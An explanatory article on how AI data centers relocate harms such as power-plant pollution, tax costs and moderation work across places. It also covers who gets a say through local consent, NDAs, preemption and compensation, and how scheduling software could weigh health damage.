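# How AI deployment relocates harms geographically and who gets a say

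## What it means to move a harm from one place to another

The utility company PSEG plans to run a 67-mile high-voltage power line through Maryland, partly because data centers are adding more demand to the regional grid than its operator expected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). That grid serves more than 65 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. A landowner on the route may get the power line while the data centers are in another state and their users are in another country.

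AI and other automated systems often serve people in one place while harming people somewhere else. These harms include exhaust from power plants, higher electricity bills, strain on water supplies, distressing work, and truck traffic on streets that used to be quiet. How the harms move is mostly a technical matter, but who gets a say in where they fall is a political question, and the growth of data centers has made it a heated one in the United States. Data centers used about 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) cites a Department of Energy study that projects they will use 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030.

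Economists call a cost external when it falls on people who took no part in the decision or sale that caused it. *Externalities* (Helbling 2017), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, gives pollution as an example. A polluter weighs its own costs and profits but leaves out what its neighbors lose in health, medical bills and business such as tourism. The price leaves those losses out too, so the firm makes more of the product than it would if it had to pay for them.

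Textbooks differ on what makes someone an outsider. OpenStax's *Key Terms* defines the idea by who takes part in the market exchange, while Penn State's *Externalities and the Social Cost of Carbon* defines it by who takes part in the decision. The people who live in the town or county where a data center stands (the host community) may have approved it through their council without buying or selling anything, which would make them outsiders only under the first definition. People outside the host community whom the pollution reaches (a downwind community) are outsiders under both, because they had no part in the sale or the vote.

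### Facilities, work and traffic

A harm can move in three ways: a company places a facility somewhere, sends work somewhere, or sends traffic along another path.

The most important facility here is the data center, a building full of servers that trains or runs AI models and other software. Its size is measured by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Meta's project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, for example, comes with 2.3 GW of new gas turbines. Roughly half of a data center's electricity runs the computing equipment, and cooling typically takes another 40%, according to Lawson and colleagues.

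A data center can serve users in another region because data travels cheaply and the delay is too short to matter for most purposes. Hajiesmaili, Ren and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI* that AI jobs can go to any of several data centers with minimal effect on response time. Companies choose among them using geographical load balancing, software that decides which region's data center runs each job. The noise, water use and exhaust stay near the servers or the power plants that feed them, even when the user is far away. These harms can therefore move when a company picks a site for a data center, and again whenever the software picks among existing sites.

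Work is even easier to move. Content moderation means reviewing what users post or what models produce and removing what breaks the rules. Data labeling means marking up text, images or video by hand so that AI models can learn from it. Both involve looking at a screen and recording a judgment, so a company can send them anywhere with an internet connection and people who know the language. American companies have done this with moderators in Kenya. The harm that moves with the work is exposure to violent or sexual material.

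This kind of harm fits the definition of an external cost less neatly than smoke does, because a moderator who signs a contract for a wage is a party to a sale. But the wage may not cover an illness that appears after the contract ends, and the moderator has no say in whether the platform outsources the work or what reaches the queue. If the company that benefits is in another country, the worker's government may also have little power over it.

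Route-planning software uses a map and current travel times to pick a route for a driver or a delivery fleet. When the highway slows, it may send drivers down a residential street, which saves them a few minutes but exposes residents to more traffic. This requires no new building and no contract with anyone along the route. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* lists the external effects of driving as carbon emissions, air pollution, danger, and congestion for other road users. Carbon does the same damage whichever street the car takes, but rerouting can move the danger and air pollution from one neighborhood to another.

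Some of these harms are older than AI. Large computing facilities date to the 1940s (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026), and data centers today also run search engines, online maps and business software. Companies sent office work abroad, and drivers cut through side streets, long before current AI models existed. AI enlarges or automates such harms. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) lists AI among the computing trends behind the growth in data centers. The Electric Power Research Institute gives AI more weight in a white paper, describing AI facilities as the likely main driver of growth in the sector's power demand. With automation, software now makes choices that a dispatcher or driver used to make, such as which street a truck takes, and it makes too many for officials to review each one.

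### Total harm and its distribution

Suppose a data center in a host town serves a distant city and burns gas whose exhaust drifts into the next county. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Place | Gain | Harm | Net | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant city | 100 | 0 | +100 | Buys the service |
| Host town | 30 | 20 | +10 | Council votes on the project |
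| Downwind county | 0 | 25 | −25 | None |
| All three | 130 | 45 | +85 | |

The project leaves the three places together 85 million better off but the county 25 million worse off. In much of the disagreement over real projects, a developer cites the combined gain and a neighbor cites the local loss.

The table shows separately how large the harm is, who bears it, and who decided. The total harm is 45, of which the town bears 20 and the county 25. The town's council made the decision, expecting a net gain of 10 and having no reason to count the county's loss.

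Each answer can change without changing the others. Equipment that halved every harm would cut the total from 45 to 22.5 and leave the shares unchanged. If the developer moved the turbines to the far edge of the town's land, the town's harm might fall to 10 and the county's rise to 35. The total would still be 45, but the council would like the project better. If the county got a vote, no figure in the table would change, but the project would probably fail unless somebody offered the county something.

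Software that measures only total harm can miss all of this. Hajiesmaili and colleagues warn that a system with the lowest overall environmental impact may not treat each region equitably, and that programs designed to seek out cheap or renewable power may send more work to water-intensive data centers in dry places such as Arizona.

People disagree about whether the 85 justifies the project. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test, still used in many cost-benefit studies, that counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and remain ahead. The invented project passes easily, but the test doesn't require the winners to pay, so a county that never sees the money has good reason to find it unconvincing. Measuring asthma and tax revenue on one scale is also a problem, and the table simply assumes it can be done.

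### Consent, preemption and compensation

Local consent is a rule or practice that requires a project to get the agreement of the place that will host it, usually through a council vote. Some places also use a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to new permits or construction, and others hold a ballot. In November 2026, voters across ten states backed restrictions on data centers, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Consent protects whoever can withhold it. In the table, the town can and the county cannot, so the county has no say even though it loses the most and the rule works as designed.

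Requiring the town's consent can also block a project that is worthwhile overall. If the town's net were −5 instead of +10, its council could refuse and cost everyone else 75 million a year. This is the best argument for preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides a lower government's law on the same matter. *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes a recent West Virginia statute that bars counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way", and reports that its drafters cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. A state answers to more of the people a project affects than a town does. But if the project benefits many people and harms only a few, a state legislature has little more reason than the town council had to consider the county's loss of 25.

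Compensation means giving money or some other benefit to the people who bear a harm, to make up for it. If the city's users paid the county 30 million through their bills, every place would gain, with the city 70 million ahead, the town 10 million and the county 5 million. Economists have two well-known proposals for dealing with external costs, but neither guarantees the county any money.

Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters an amount equal to the harm they do to others. A tax of 45 would push the developer to buy any equipment that reduced the harm and cost less than it saved in tax. This deals well with the total, but if the state treasury keeps the revenue, the county is still down 25.

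Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the affected parties could settle such matters by bargaining. According to Helbling, this works only if property rights are well defined, negotiating costs are low, and there is no uncertainty or unequal access to information. Data center disputes often fail to meet the last condition. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) observes that estimates of the facilities' impact vary greatly because analysts lack access to company data on construction and operations. Property rights raise a more basic difficulty because they determine who pays. The developer must pay to pollute if the county has a right to clean air, but the county must pay for relief if the developer has a right to emit.

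The closest thing to a Coasean bargain in practice is the community benefit agreement, a contract in which a developer promises a community money, jobs or limits on its operations in return for support. Who the agreement covers depends on who takes part in the negotiations, and a developer who needs only the host town's vote has little reason to include the county.

### Who holds which power in the United States

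Towns and counties decide through zoning what an owner may build on a parcel, and a data center sits on a single site, so they can regulate it this way. In spring 2026 the county commission of Box Elder, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre project over local protests. Another county could have refused. But states give local governments their powers and can take them back, as West Virginia did.

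States regulate the utilities. A state commission typically approves the rates that ratepayers (anyone who pays a regulated utility for electricity, including households) are charged. Federal law also leaves states most of the authority over where power plants go. States do most of the daily work of regulating air pollution, too. The federal Environmental Protection Agency sets the requirements under the Clean Air Act, and state or local agencies issue most of the permits under plans that the EPA has approved. These agencies are based where the smokestack stands, but exhaust can cross a state line, as it has from the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi.

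The federal government has a narrower role. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and the wholesale markets where power plants sell electricity, except in most of Texas, whose grid does not trade power with its neighbors. Federal agencies license nuclear plants, approve interstate gas pipelines and decide what anyone may build on federal land. States have mostly decided the routes of power lines. FERC could overrule a state only in areas designated by the Department of Energy, which had finalized none as of December 2025.

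That balance shifted a little on December 3, 2026, when President Trump signed a permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, Axios). The law sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews and weakens states' ability to challenge projects over water quality or to delay certain interstate lines. It does not change zoning. Because the vast majority of data centers stand on private land, their developers still need approval from state and local authorities (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026, *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*).

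Congress could probably go much further. Its options range from a broad clause overriding state and local limits to national minimum standards that states may exceed, as under the Clean Air Act, according to the website Legis1's summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report. The most likely legal basis is Congress's power over interstate commerce, though no court has ruled directly on whether that power covers data centers. Congress may also attach conditions to federal grants, as long as states have a real choice to refuse the money, but it may not order state legislators or officials to act on its behalf.

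## How data center sites are chosen and who lives near them

The search for a data center site usually starts with electricity. ASHRAE, a professional society for building engineers, advises planners to check power and grid capacity early, because the wait for a connection now largely determines whether a project is feasible. In central Ohio, Sentinel Data Centers cancelled a $1 billion project because the grid had no capacity left for it, according to Latitude Media. The parcel did have the right zoning and access to water and fiber-optic cable.

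Developers next consider land, fiber, water and taxes. Northern Virginia has 13% of the world's reported data center capacity. JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, attributes this partly to a strong fiber network, cheap and reliable electricity, and available land. Few places have all of these, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that developers may have to trade off good land against access to power and water. Another law firm, Nixon Peabody (2026), now tells clients that they need local acceptance as well as power.

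### When residents find out

Once a place looks promising, the developer usually secures the land with an option, a contract that gives the holder the right to buy a parcel at an agreed price before a deadline. Sometimes a broker takes the option first and then offers the site to data center companies, as Wicks explains in a blog post. An option costs much less than the land, so a developer that can't get power or zoning approval can let it lapse.

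Landowners may not know who is buying their land. Quartz (2026) describes purchases through shell companies, whose owners can be hard to identify from public records. Delaware and Nevada let people form such companies without disclosing who owns them.

Officials who negotiate with the developer often sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which can bar them from revealing the company's name or even the project's existence. They refer to the project by a code name, such as "Project Lightning". The sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 Virginia projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found NDAs and apparent shell companies in most of them. Even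 a state representative, Danny McCormick of Louisiana, said he didn't know about an Amazon data center planned for his own parish until it was announced, according to Type Investigations (2026).

Meanwhile, the developer asks the utility to study whether it can serve the site and negotiates a power agreement. If the land needs rezoning or annexation, a public vote follows. The developer then seeks building and environmental permits, though the order of these steps varies. Residents often first hear of the project shortly before the public vote, and sometimes after other important votes.

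In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000, for example, the public got late notice of a data center project. Wisconsin Watch found that the city's development corporation signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) in December 2023 with a shell company working for Meta. In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with a second shell company, and in November it created a special tax district to help fund the project. Neither meeting's agenda mentioned a data center. The corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after the NDA and after the city had settled on the site, but still did not name the company.

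In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, Applied Digital is building a data center campus near a town of about 1,000 people. Its first phase will draw 300 MW, enough for roughly 200,000 homes. State officials signed nondisclosure agreements in December 2024. A development board approved the deal in April 2026, the state announced it in May, and residents questioned the company at a town hall in June. Officials there cited an environmental study that found negligible impact, but acknowledged that the public would not see it.

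Residents who learn about a project late can still influence the outcome. The council in Menomonie, Wisconsin, changed its zoning rules in 2024 to count data centers as warehouses, more than a year before the city announced a proposal for a $1.6 billion data center. After public feedback, the mayor put the project on hold and the council reversed the change. But the residents had to get a decision undone, which is usually harder than influencing it beforehand.

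Companies keep data center plans secret partly so that competitors don't learn where they are expanding. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, also told NPR that an unannounced campus is inside information under securities law, so an NDA protects officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. These are good reasons to hide a company's name for a while, but weaker ones for hiding a project's water use or tax breaks. West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, negotiated a $10 billion data center without NDAs and posted the power, water and land agreements online.

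Secrecy also helps developers bargain. A company that talks to several counties knows what each has offered, while each county may know only its own offer. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor barred the agencies he oversees from signing NDAs on data center projects. Innis (2026), in *To NDA Or Not To NDA Your Data Center Proposal?*, reports that some companies are reconsidering NDAs. Banning them would not guarantee the public early notice. Officials in DeForest, Wisconsin, signed no NDA, but their staff worked with a developer and the local utility for seven months before the public announcement.

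### How states compete with tax breaks

At least 38 states offer tax incentives for data centers, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). The most common incentive exempts servers and related equipment from sales tax. The exemption is valuable because equipment makes up most of a data center's cost and operators replace it about every five years. Operators in Virginia reported investing $48.6 billion in fiscal 2025, including $33.2 billion in exempt equipment and software, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The exemption saved them $1.94 billion in state and local taxes.

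Many states badly underestimated the cost. The figures below come from Bloomberg Government, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026) and the watchdog group Good Jobs First, whose findings AutoInformed published.

| State | Earlier figure for revenue forgone | Later figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia (state share only) | About $100 million a year, initial projection | $1.6 billion, fiscal 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
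| Texas | $130 million, initial estimate | Over $1 billion, fiscal 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
| Georgia | About $330 million, first forecast for fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion, revised forecast | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Ohio | $555 million, 2024 | $1.6 billion, 2025 | AutoInformed |

These totals are incomplete because 14 states with exemptions publish no comprehensive annual figure. Louisiana is giving Meta $3.3 billion in tax breaks for a single data center in Richland Parish, according to a Sherwood News analysis cited by Fortune (2026).

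Whether a tax exemption pays for itself depends mainly on how many data centers would have come without it. Virginia's report assumes 10% of the investment would have come anyway. Researchers at the University of Georgia put the share in their state at 70%, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025).

Whether the exemption raises or loses tax revenue depends on how many of the data centers would have come without it. According to the Virginia report, the investments of fiscal 2024 and 2025 will generate $5.3 billion in state and local taxes through 2029, while governments give up another $3.2 billion through the exemption. Without the exemption, governments would collect both kinds of tax, but only from the data centers that still came. They would collect about $0.9 billion if 10% came and about $6.0 billion if 70% did, compared with $5.3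 billion under the exemption. The break-even point is about 62%.

The exemption also moves money between places. About two-thirds of the $5.3 billion goes to local governments, largely through property taxes, while the state gives up most of the sales tax. In November 2026, JLARC's staff estimated that the exemption had saved companies $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 through 2025 and had brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for every dollar companies saved (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). The estimate leaves out local taxes, so a host county can gain overall while taxpayers elsewhere in Virginia pay for the incentive.

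A tax break that benefits one state may bring no benefit to the country. If it draws to Virginia a data center that would otherwise have gone to Ohio, Virginia gains what Ohio loses. But a state that drops its exemption alone may lose projects to other states, so each state has a reason to keep its exemption even if all would be better off with none.

The National Taxpayers Union disputes that these exemptions are subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. That is a fair objection to treating the whole sum as a gift to one industry, but the states still give up the revenue. In 2026, 28 of the 38 states considered cutting or ending their incentives, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026), and Ohio's governor paused the state's program for new applicants.

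### Do data centers go to poor or minority communities?

Critics often say that companies put data centers in poor or minority communities. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) provides the best national evidence on location. The researchers took 5,105 U.S. data center campuses from a commercial dataset, including projects announced by March 2026, and matched each to its census tract, a statistical area of roughly 4,000 people. They used 2020 census data throughout, so any trend reflects where companies build rather than how neighborhoods change.

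| Average for census tracts | Past sites (2010–2023) | New sites (2024–2025) | Planned sites (2026–2030) | Tracts without sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square km | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | about 2,080 |
| Median income | $95,216 | $112,908 | $91,608 | about $85,700 |
| Share in poverty | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Non-Hispanic white share | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Rural share | 8% | 22% | 41% | 22–23% |

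The claim does not hold nationally for income. Tracts with data centers have higher median incomes than those without in all three periods, and their poverty rates are the same or lower. Whether the claim holds for race depends on the period. Past sites are in tracts with a smaller white share than the rest of the country, while planned sites are in tracts with a slightly larger one, and both differences are statistically significant. The clearest trend is toward sparsely populated places, which fits the search for large parcels.

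*Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025), a study for the research group Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, examined the areas around 550 data centers regulated by the Environmental Protection Agency, just under 10% of the national total. About 4 million people live within a mile of these sites. The share of people of color among these residents is higher than the national median, but they are usually not poorer. Their exposure to fine particles, nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot is also above the national median.

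Within that one-mile zone, neighborhoods with more people of color had dirtier air. Hampton and Nost found no statistically significant link between low income and air pollution nationally, but when they ranked neighborhoods against others in the same state, poorer ones tended to have more nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot.

The pollution figures cover all sources, including traffic and factories, so they cannot show how much the data centers added. People living near a data center in a dense city may have been breathing dirty air before it was built. The sample also leaves out facilities without permits, such as xAI's in Memphis. A national average can also hide serious pollution in individual poor neighborhoods.

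Neither study shows why companies chose these places. Older data centers may be in diverse areas because those areas had fiber and customers. To test for intent, researchers would need to compare the chosen sites with rejected ones that had similar power, land and tax breaks, or obtain the companies' internal records. A company can add to an unequal burden without intending to, so residents may have a valid complaint even if nobody chose the site because of their race or income.

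For planned sites, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues suggest that sparsely populated communities probably have fewer lawyers and planners to negotiate with a large company, though they did not measure this. Secrecy would make the disadvantage worse, since a small planning office would have less time to find outside help.

### Location and total pollution

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also asked whether data centers are moving to places with dirtier electricity. They divided the country into 13 grid regions, where the local air pollution from one extra megawatt-hour (MWh) does between about $4 and $17 of damage. They then split the change in total damage into two parts:

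ΔE = Σ φⱼ δ̄ⱼ ΔQ + Σ φⱼ Q̄ Δδⱼ

Here E is total damage, Q is the electricity that all data centers use, δⱼ is the share used by data center j, and φⱼ is the damage per MWh at its location. A bar means the average of the starting and ending values, and Δ means the change between them. The first sum is the effect of growth in power use, and the second is the effect of changes in location.

Suppose data centers use 10 million MWh, half in a region where each MWh causes $5 of damage and half in one where it causes $15. The total damage is $100 million. If their use doubles and the dirtier region's share rises to 60%, the damage rises to $220 million. Of the extra $120 million, growth accounts for $105 million and the change in location for $15 million.

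Changes in where data centers are located reduced local air pollution damage by about 12% and carbon emissions by about 4% between 2010 and 2025, compared with keeping the 2010 pattern. From 2024 to 2030, growth in power use accounts for about 97% of the projected increase in both, and changes in location for about 3%. The total increase is very uncertain because many announced projects will never open. The split between growth and location should be more reliable, provided the projects companies build are spread across the country like the announced ones.

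Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues measured how much the pattern of data center locations is changing under current plans. This does not establish their conclusion that policies nudging data centers toward cleaner places would do little about total pollution, because a strong policy could change the pattern much more. Damage per MWh is four times as high in some regions as in others, so moving a project could matter a great deal to the people who breathe the exhaust.

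The people exposed to pollution from the power plants that supply a data center may not live near the data center itself. The damage estimates don't identify who is exposed, and the one-mile comparison covers only people close to the data centers. A data center in a prosperous suburb may draw power from a plant beside a poor town, or the reverse. The national findings on income and race therefore describe the communities that host data centers but don't show who lives downwind of the power plants.

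## How power drawn from the grid spreads pollution, and how scheduling software moves it

All the power plants on a grid feed the same wires, so nobody can trace a data center's electricity to a single plant. To find out who breathes the pollution, researchers have to estimate which plants run harder because of data centers, where the wind carries their emissions, and how many people those emissions reach. Most of data centers' air emissions come from electricity they buy from the grid rather than from fuel they burn themselves, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026).

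### From a computing job to a death estimate

*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) estimates the health damage from data centers in the contiguous United States. It uses COBRA, an EPA model that converts a change in emissions into illnesses, deaths and dollar costs for each county.

The calculation starts with electricity use, which is roughly 30,000 MWh for training a language model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1. To cover all computing jobs, Han and colleagues assigned estimates of each state's data center electricity use to 14 grid regions. They then had to decide which plants supplied the power. If data centers used 10% of a region's electricity, the researchers attributed 10% of the emissions of every plant in the region to data centers.

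The most important pollutant is fine particulate matter (PM2.5), particles small enough to get deep into the lungs. Power plants emit some of it directly, and their sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides form more of it in the air. COBRA uses a table of how much a ton of each pollutant emitted in one place raises the concentration in every county. Using this table instead of a full simulation of the atmosphere makes COBRA quick to run but too rough for decisions about a single site.

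The next step turns concentrations into deaths, using a function of this form:

ΔD = D × (1 − e^(−βΔC))

Here D is the number of deaths in a county in a normal year, ΔC is the added PM2.5 in micrograms per cubic meter, and β measures how strongly the death rate rises with pollution. The function is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of the death rate rises in a straight line with the concentration. COBRA uses a low β of 0.00639 and a high β of 0.01133, so an extra 10 micrograms per cubic meter would raise the death rate by about 6.6% or 12%.

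If 10,000 people die each year in a large county and data centers add 0.05 micrograms to its air, the formula gives 3.2 extra deaths a year with the low coefficient and 5.7 with the high one. The EPA assumes that particles do harm at any level, so exhaust from a plant that meets every legal limit still adds to the estimated deaths.

Finally, the model assigns a dollar value to the deaths, based on what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. At that value, the invented county's loss is $32 million to $57 million a year. COBRA adds the cost of illnesses such as asthma and heart attacks.

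In January 2026, the EPA stopped calculating the health care savings from limits on air pollution and now considers only the costs to industry, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*.

### Which places bear the damage

The table gives the main results from Han and colleagues. The 2028 figures depend on how fast data centers grow. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh.

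| | 2023 | 2028, low growth | 2028, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 176 TWh | 325 TWh | 580 TWh |
| Deaths | 433 | 705 | 1,262 |
| Health cost | $6.7 billion | $11.7 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Part due to power plants | $6.2 billion | $10.8 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Health cost per household | $47 | $79 | $142 |

These figures are midpoints. With COBRA's low and high coefficients, the health cost for 2023 ranges from $5.0 billion to $8.3 billion. Data centers account for only about 1.3% of the health cost of all the fuel that Americans burn in power plants, factories, homes and other fixed places.

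In the worst-affected county, the cost per household is roughly $330 a year, about seven times the national average. In the least-affected county, it is less than $2. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help supply data centers in neighboring Virginia.

The damage from data centers closely follows the damage from the power grid as a whole, with a correlation of 0.90 across counties. This is partly because Han and colleagues gave data centers the same share of every plant's emissions within a region, which left little room for the two patterns to differ there.

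Pollution from the data centers themselves can also cross state lines. Most data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and operators test them regularly. Han and colleagues collected the air permits for Virginia's generators and assumed that actual emissions were 10% of what the permits allow (the true figure for 2023 was about 7%). They estimated 13 to 19 deaths a year and a health cost of $220 million to $300 million. The table shows some of the ten counties and independent cities with the highest cost per household.

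| Rank | Place | Annual cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fairfax City, Virginia | $99.50 |
| 2 | Falls Church, Virginia | $58.30 |
| 3 | Montgomery County, Maryland | $46.90 |
| 4 | Frederick County, Maryland | $44.10 |
| 5 | Carroll County, Maryland | $41.00 |
| 7 | Fairfax County, Virginia | $36.40 |
| 10 | Loudoun County, Virginia | $29.60 |

Three Maryland counties rank above Loudoun, which has more data centers than any other county. Montgomery County also has the highest total cost, at $19.9 million a year compared with Loudoun's $5.4 million, partly because more people live there. Of the two county governments, only Loudoun's can approve or refuse these data centers and collect taxes from them.

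The generators usually run 10 to 20 hours a year for maintenance, but they could run more in future. The EPA clarified in 2025 that operators may, under certain conditions, use them for up to 50 hours a year to support the grid outside emergencies. If every generator emitted as much as its permit allows, for instance during a long regional blackout, the health cost would rise to between $2.2 billion and $3.0 billion.

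### Why estimates of the total differ

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) put the damage much higher, at $24.6 billion a year, using power data for about 2,800 individual data centers and a different pollution model, AP4. *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated deaths using an hourly model of the grid and a detailed simulation of atmospheric chemistry.

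| | Han and colleagues | Muller | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Plants counted | Regional average | Regional average | Plants that respond to the added demand |
| Deaths | 433 | About 460 (implied) | 650 |
| Damage from local air pollution | $6.7 billion | $4.6 billion | – |
| Damage from greenhouse gases | – | $20.0 billion | – |

Greenhouse gases account for most of the gap in dollars. Muller valued each ton of carbon dioxide at about $190. Using an older federal value of about $50 lowers his total to $9.9 billion. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a plant emits it, and much of that damage falls on other countries and on people not yet born. The $4.6 billion is the relevant figure for the question of who lives downwind.

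That figure is lower than Han and colleagues' $6.7 billion, even though Muller's data centers used about 40% more electricity. One reason is that Muller counted only deaths, at about $10 million each, while Han and colleagues' total includes illness and comes to more than $15 million per death. Another is that Muller used the sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions that power plants reported for 2025, while COBRA's figures are projections that reflect the regulations in force in May 2018.

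Estimates of a data center's pollution also depend on which power plants are assumed to supply it. Suppose a region produces 1,000 MWh, of which 600 come from a nuclear plant and 400 from a coal plant that emits one kilogram of sulfur dioxide per MWh. A data center uses 100 MWh, or 10% of the total. An average calculation assigns it 10% of the emissions, or 40 kilograms. But if the data center shut down, the nuclear plant would probably keep running at full power and the coal plant would cut its output by 100 MWh. A marginal calculation therefore assigns the data center 100 kilograms.

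Average figures are a reasonable way to divide existing pollution among everyone who uses the grid. Marginal figures are better for predicting how much pollution one more data center will add, at least until companies build or retire power plants in response. Marginal figures can be lower than average ones if a clean plant supplies the extra power.

Chen and colleagues used the marginal method, modeling more than 10,000 generators hour by hour. They estimated 513 deaths from PM2.5 and 137 from ozone in 2023, while Han and colleagues estimated 401 from power plants that year. Edwards (2026) reported in *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths* that data centers accounted for 3.8% of electricity but 5.3% of the deaths from power generation. Data centers' electricity therefore caused about 40% more deaths per MWh than the average.

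The marginal method also changes where the harm appears. Plants in the Ohio Valley, which has more old coal and gas plants, are likely to meet new demand in Virginia, according to MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers' long-distance damage to air quality*. Virginia and Texas had the most data center demand, but their death rates from the pollution were about half those of most Midwestern states. Iowa and Nebraska had some of the highest rates. Kansas, South Dakota, Missouri and Arkansas had elevated rates despite having few data centers, Edwards noted. Midwestern air also contains a lot of ammonia, much of it from farms, which helps exhaust gases turn into particles.

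Muller found the greatest damage from air pollution in large cities, because even a tiny rise in PM2.5 affects millions of people there. Houston, Dallas and San Antonio each lose more than $10 million a year. Death rates are highest in the Midwest, but preventing the most deaths would also require looking at big cities.

### Modeled deaths and measured benefits

Nobody has observed these deaths directly. Han and colleagues call their results a first-order approximation and warn against using them to support or oppose a particular project. Better records would not solve this, because the effect is too small to detect in any one place. In the invented county above, pollution from data centers causes three to six of the 10,000 deaths each year, while chance commonly moves the annual count by about 100.

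The added pollution is small too. Chen and colleagues estimate an annual average increase of 0.02 to 0.08 micrograms per cubic meter, while the federal limit on total PM2.5 is 9. The death estimates assume that even such small amounts do harm in proportion to their size. Three teams using different models estimated between 430 and 650 deaths, which is somewhat reassuring. But they all relied on epidemiological research linking PM2.5 to death rates, so an error there would affect every estimate.

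Another objection, from Muller, is that the damage looks small beside what AI may add to the economy. He assumed that AI accounts for 15% of data centers' electricity use, which makes its share of the damage $3.7 billion. That would equal 2.4% of the economic gain if AI raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by 0.5%, or about 12% if AI raised it by only 0.1%.

AI's share of the electricity has probably grown since the 2025 source that Muller used, but that hardly affects his conclusion. Even if AI were responsible for the full $24.6 billion, the damage would be about 16% of a 0.5% gain in GDP. (It is not responsible for all of it, since cryptocurrency mining alone causes a quarter.)

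This argument is a strong test of whether AI is worthwhile overall, but it doesn't help the people who breathe the exhaust unless someone shares the gain with them. Muller's own state figures show how far apart the gains and the damage can be. California's data centers produce 37% of the industry's GDP and 2% of its damage. In North Dakota, the damage is more than five times the industry's contribution to the state's GDP, though most of it probably comes from greenhouse gases and falls elsewhere.

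### How software chooses where a job runs

A company with several data centers can change who breathes the exhaust without building anything, because its geographical load balancing software decides where each job runs. The software repeats this decision every few minutes or every hour. In its simplest form, it solves the following problem:

minimize Σ pᵢwᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢ = M and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ Kᵢ

Here pᵢ is the price of electricity at data center i, and wᵢ is the energy used by the jobs that the software sends there. The first condition ensures that every job is sent to a data center, where M is the total energy the jobs need. The second keeps each data center within its capacity, Kᵢ. The company can also rule out data centers that are too far away to answer a user quickly or are in countries where it cannot legally send the data.

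The scheduling problem does not include health damage. Suppose power costs $50 per MWh in region A and $35 in region B, and generating each MWh does $20 of health damage in A and $60 in B. Moving 100 MWh of work from A to B would save the firm $1,500 but add $4,000 of health damage.

Han and colleagues propose adding the health damage per MWh, hᵢ, to the price, so that the software minimizes Σ (pᵢ + hᵢ)wᵢ. Region A then costs $70 per MWh and region B $95, so the work stays in A. The firm could do this voluntarily, or a government could charge it for the damage. In this example, a charge of 40% of the damage would be enough to keep the work in A.

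The combined cost can be low even if one region bears nearly all of it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*, therefore add a penalty for the heaviest burden on any region:

minimize Σ pᵢwᵢ + μ × max(Eᵢ)

Eᵢ is the environmental burden at data center i over the whole period, and μ is the weight the company gives that burden. A higher μ means the company spends more on electricity to relieve the worst-off region. Philosophers and economists call this aim minimax fairness, since it minimizes the maximum burden. It doesn't require equal burdens, which a company could achieve by making the cleaner regions dirtier.

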